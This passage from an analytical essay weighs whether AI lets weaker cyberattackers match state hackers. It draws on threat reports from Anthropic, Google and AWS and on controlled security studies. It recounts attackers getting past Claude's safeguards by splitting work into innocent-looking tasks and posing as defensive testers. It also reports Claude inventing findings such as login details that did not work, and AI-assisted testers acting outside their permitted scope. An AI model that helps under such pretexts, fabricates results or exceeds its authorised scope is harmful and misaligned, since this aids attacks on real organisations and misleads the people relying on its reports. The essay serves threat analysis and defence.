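Even if the estimate is right, the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. If each target used to take 100 hours of skilled work and AI now does 85 of them, a team can handle nearly seven times as many targets. But if checking the AI's claims adds 15 hours per target, that falls to about three times as many.

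AI advice is easier to check here than in much other work, however. The Kenyan business owners described earlier had no quick way to tell good advice from bad, but an attacker can find out at once whether a password works. Under the advice model, attackers need less judgement because they can see from the target's response when the AI is wrong. This may be why the firewall attacker got so far with so little understanding. Quick feedback does not help an attacker work out what to do after a failure, which is where that attacker got stuck.

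A Russian-speaking espionage group gained mainly speed. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how the group used AI to monitor whether security products had detected its software and to rebuild the software when they had. Detection normally forces attackers to stop and make new tools, which takes time and money. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight.

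Other experienced attackers have used AI to search for flaws in software. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a North Korean group that sent an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google thinks this much work would have been impractical without AI. The report also describes an attack tool based on a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It is the first such tool that Google believes an attacker developed with AI, which Google inferred from the style of the code, including an invented severity score. Prominent criminals planned to use the tool on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first.

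### Have lone attackers caught up with states?

In September 2026, Google warned that AI gives weaker attackers the reach of a state, according to the headline of *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). Anthropic went further that month, writing that AI had "leveled the playing field" and that intent now distinguishes criminals from states more than sophistication does.

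Its best example is a French-speaking activist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. With Claude's help, the activist found and used a previously undocumented flaw. The stolen data included about 140,000 records with people's political opinions. The activist also built a search engine on the dark web that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement.

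Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates studying computing, targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so the pair were not complete novices. They resemble the trained people in the biological threshold count.

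The table compares the main cases. It separates what the attackers achieved from the gain that the evidence best supports.

| Attacker | Skill without AI | Scale | Result | Best-supported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal described by AWS | Low to medium | Over 600 firewalls | Several networks breached, well-defended ones abandoned | More targets |
| Extortionist, 2025 | Unclear | At least 17 organisations | Data stolen, ransoms of up to $500,000 demanded | More targets |
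| Lone activist, 2026 | Unclear | 42 organisations | At least 14 breached | More targets, probably skill |
| Chinese-speaking group with students, 2026 | Some training | About 50 organisations | Data stolen from several, possible zero-days found | Speed |
| Chinese state-linked group, 2025 | High | About 30 organisations | A handful breached | More targets at once |
| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | High | More than 20 organisations | Email taken from at least eight | Speed |

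The activist broke into a third of the targets, a higher share than the Chinese state-linked group if "a handful" means five or six. But the activist attacked political parties, think-tanks and media outlets, which are probably easier to break into than the technology companies and government agencies on the state group's list. Researchers would have to compare success against similar targets to show that lone attackers have caught up, and the criminal AWS described clearly had not in early 2026.

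A fair test would also require knowing how skilled the activist was beforehand. Anthropic saw what the activist did with Claude and presents it as a case of AI closing the capability gap, but a gifted programmer might have done much of it without AI, though more slowly. The AWS case is better evidence on this point because the failures show the limits of the attacker's own ability.

States also keep an advantage in using what they steal. The Russian-speaking group stole the software of a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the design. A government at war can use that knowledge directly, whereas a lone criminal would have to find a buyer. The same access to secrets is more useful to an organisation that can act on them, much as knowing the price of fish at another beach was more useful to the owner of a large boat.

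The second half of Anthropic's claim, about intent, has better support. The attackers used much the same methods, but the spies collected military information, the criminals demanded money and the activist exposed political opponents. Toyama's theory predicts these differences, whether or not the attackers are equally skilled.

Automation may suit some of these aims better than others. In November 2026, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026). Such tools are fast but leave obvious traces. This may not bother an extortionist, whose victim will soon get a ransom note anyway, but it matters much more to a spy who wants to read someone's email for a year.

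### Novices and professionals on the same task

Controlled studies avoid some of these problems, because researchers know how skilled the participants are and what they do without AI. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its original code. Defenders do this to understand malicious software, and attackers do it to find flaws. Each person worked on two programs, with AI help on one chosen at random. The researchers scored written explanations out of 8 and divided the score by the time taken.

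Novices understood programs about 98% faster by this measure with AI, and their rate was no longer detectably different from the experts'. The experts gained little. This looks like strong levelling, but the size of the novices' gain is doubtful because the paper gives their rate without AI as 0.04 points a minute in one place and 0.06 in another. Their rate with AI was 0.07, so if the higher figure is right, the gain was only about a sixth.

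Individual results also varied widely around the average. When Basque and colleagues ranked everyone by how well they did with AI, the top ten included five novices and five experts, but the bottom ten included nine novices and one expert. AI let some novices work like experts, but not others. It was most useful for recognising standard pieces of code and least useful for finding security flaws. Three participants reported a nonexistent flaw that the AI had suggested, and the more often people asked it to find flaws, the less well they tended to understand the program.

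*Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) reports a study run in 2024 and 2025 with GPT-4o as the default model. The models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4o and much better at finding flaws, so both the experts and the novices might gain more today.

A newer study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a task closer to a real attack. Forty people had eight hours to test the security of a practice network. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Participants earned points for each security problem they demonstrated, with more points for serious ones.

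| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Found a problem on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Acted outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the highest score came from someone without it. That person scored about 12 times the median for participants without AI and earned 30% of that group's points. The top scorer with AI scored 2.4 times the median for participants with AI and earned 10% of their points. Scores were therefore much more equal with AI, both in absolute points and as ratios, as we would expect if AI had a levelling effect.

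The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the groups were made up of different people and one outstanding tester accounts for much of the difference. If that tester had happened to be in the AI group, they might have scored even higher than 158. A better test would have the same people work on similar networks with and without AI.

The AI agent also did the task once alone and scored 76 points, more than the average for people who had its help. But it didn't get into the internal network, while most people with AI did. Yu and colleagues found that participants stepped in 1,131 times, nearly half of them to tell the agent what to do next. The agent could replace a human tester for someone who only wants a long list of problems. Human direction still helps in getting further into a network, so skill probably still matters for serious attacks.

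### Who is missing from the record

The controlled studies suggest that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users, and the published attacks suggest that both weaker and stronger attackers have gained. But the published cases cannot show how many attackers of each kind use AI, because companies see only some attackers and choose which of those to write about.

Suppose 900 unskilled and 100 skilled attackers use one company's AI. The company catches half of the unskilled attackers and a tenth of the skilled ones, who are better at hiding. Skilled attackers are then 10% of the attackers but about 2% of those caught. If the company publishes the five most interesting cases from each group, skilled attackers make up half the cases in its report.

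Both biases are visible in practice. AWS learned so much about the firewall attack because the attacker left plans, stolen login details and source code on a server that anyone could reach. A more careful criminal with the same tools might never have appeared in a report. Anthropic's report covers only the most notable and novel cases.

Skilled attackers can avoid an AI provider's attention in several ways. The activist worked for a month through access keys stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared to come from them. The Chinese state-linked group divided its work into small tasks that looked innocent and claimed to be doing defensive tests. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it also misses anyone who uses an open-weight model.

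Threat reports are also unlikely to include beginners who asked a chatbot for help with an attack and got nowhere, since their attempts leave no victims. The reports could therefore describe several impressive novices even if AI helped only a tiny fraction of those who tried. Judging telecentres by their most successful operators has the same problem.

The companies also have commercial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell security services, and a frightening report may bring in customers. An AI developer may want to show that it is vigilant. These interests don't make the individual cases false, and the AWS case is enough to show that someone with limited skill can now attack hundreds of organisations.

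### Which defenders gain

Defenders can use AI to find flaws, fix them and notice intruders. Google's agents Big Sleep and CodeMender find and fix flaws, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from the Chinese espionage campaign. Microsoft (2026) says in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that AI is speeding up both attack and defence and has cut the security cycle from days to minutes. Coker (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Magazine* that Microsoft thinks attackers now have the advantage.

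Giving trusted defenders early access to the strongest models could restore some of their advantage, because they could repair flaws before attackers learn to find them. Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it feared misuse, according to a Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but Anthropic says that every attempt to get the model failed. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, though some may have gone undetected.

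A head start is useful only to organisations that can act on it. Suppose defenders and attackers can each find five flaws in a bank's systems and five in a small clinic's, and both organisations fix all five. AI then lets everyone find 50 in each. In a month, the bank's large security team fixes 45, while the clinic's part-time technician still fixes five. Attackers can now exploit five flaws at the bank and 45 at the clinic, although both organisations had the same AI.

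Large organisations also have more people who can check AI output. In a survey of 167 people with security testing experience, Yu and colleagues found that 75% of those who used AI checked its output substantially before relying on it, and 87% said people still had to intervene. A small firm without a security specialist may not know which of 50 warnings matter. The evidence that large organisations gain more is mostly indirect, but it fits the finding from other kinds of work that weaker users do badly when they must sort good output from bad.

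Defenders face limits that attackers do not. In the practice network, people with AI acted outside the permitted area 505 times, compared with eight for those without it, and four people accounted for most of the 505. A professional who does this may break a contract or the law, whereas a criminal is already acting without permission. Safeguards can also interrupt defenders' legitimate work. Yu and colleagues chose the DeepSeek model partly because it would support authorised tests without frequent interruptions, while the state-linked spies got Claude's help by pretending to be defenders.

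Small organisations may also lose the protection of not being worth attacking. If an attack takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time and brings in $2,000 on average, a criminal will leave that victim alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes a $1,500 profit. Anthropic therefore expects more attacks on such victims. Criminals who give up on well-defended targets, as those AWS described did, will have more of these victims to turn to.

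Some gains reach organisations with no security team. When Google found the criminals' zero-day, it worked with the software's maker, and a patch from the maker can protect every customer who installs it. Fishermen in Kerala without phones benefited similarly when others used theirs. A company that hosts email for thousands of small firms can also defend them all at once, so a clinic might benefit more from its provider's AI than from any tool it could run itself.

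The most useful defences against unskilled attackers do not require AI. AWS recommends installing updates, using strong passwords with a second login check and keeping firewall controls off the open internet. These measures would have stopped most of what the attacker it described did. They are cheap, but someone in the organisation has to know they are needed and find time to put them in place.
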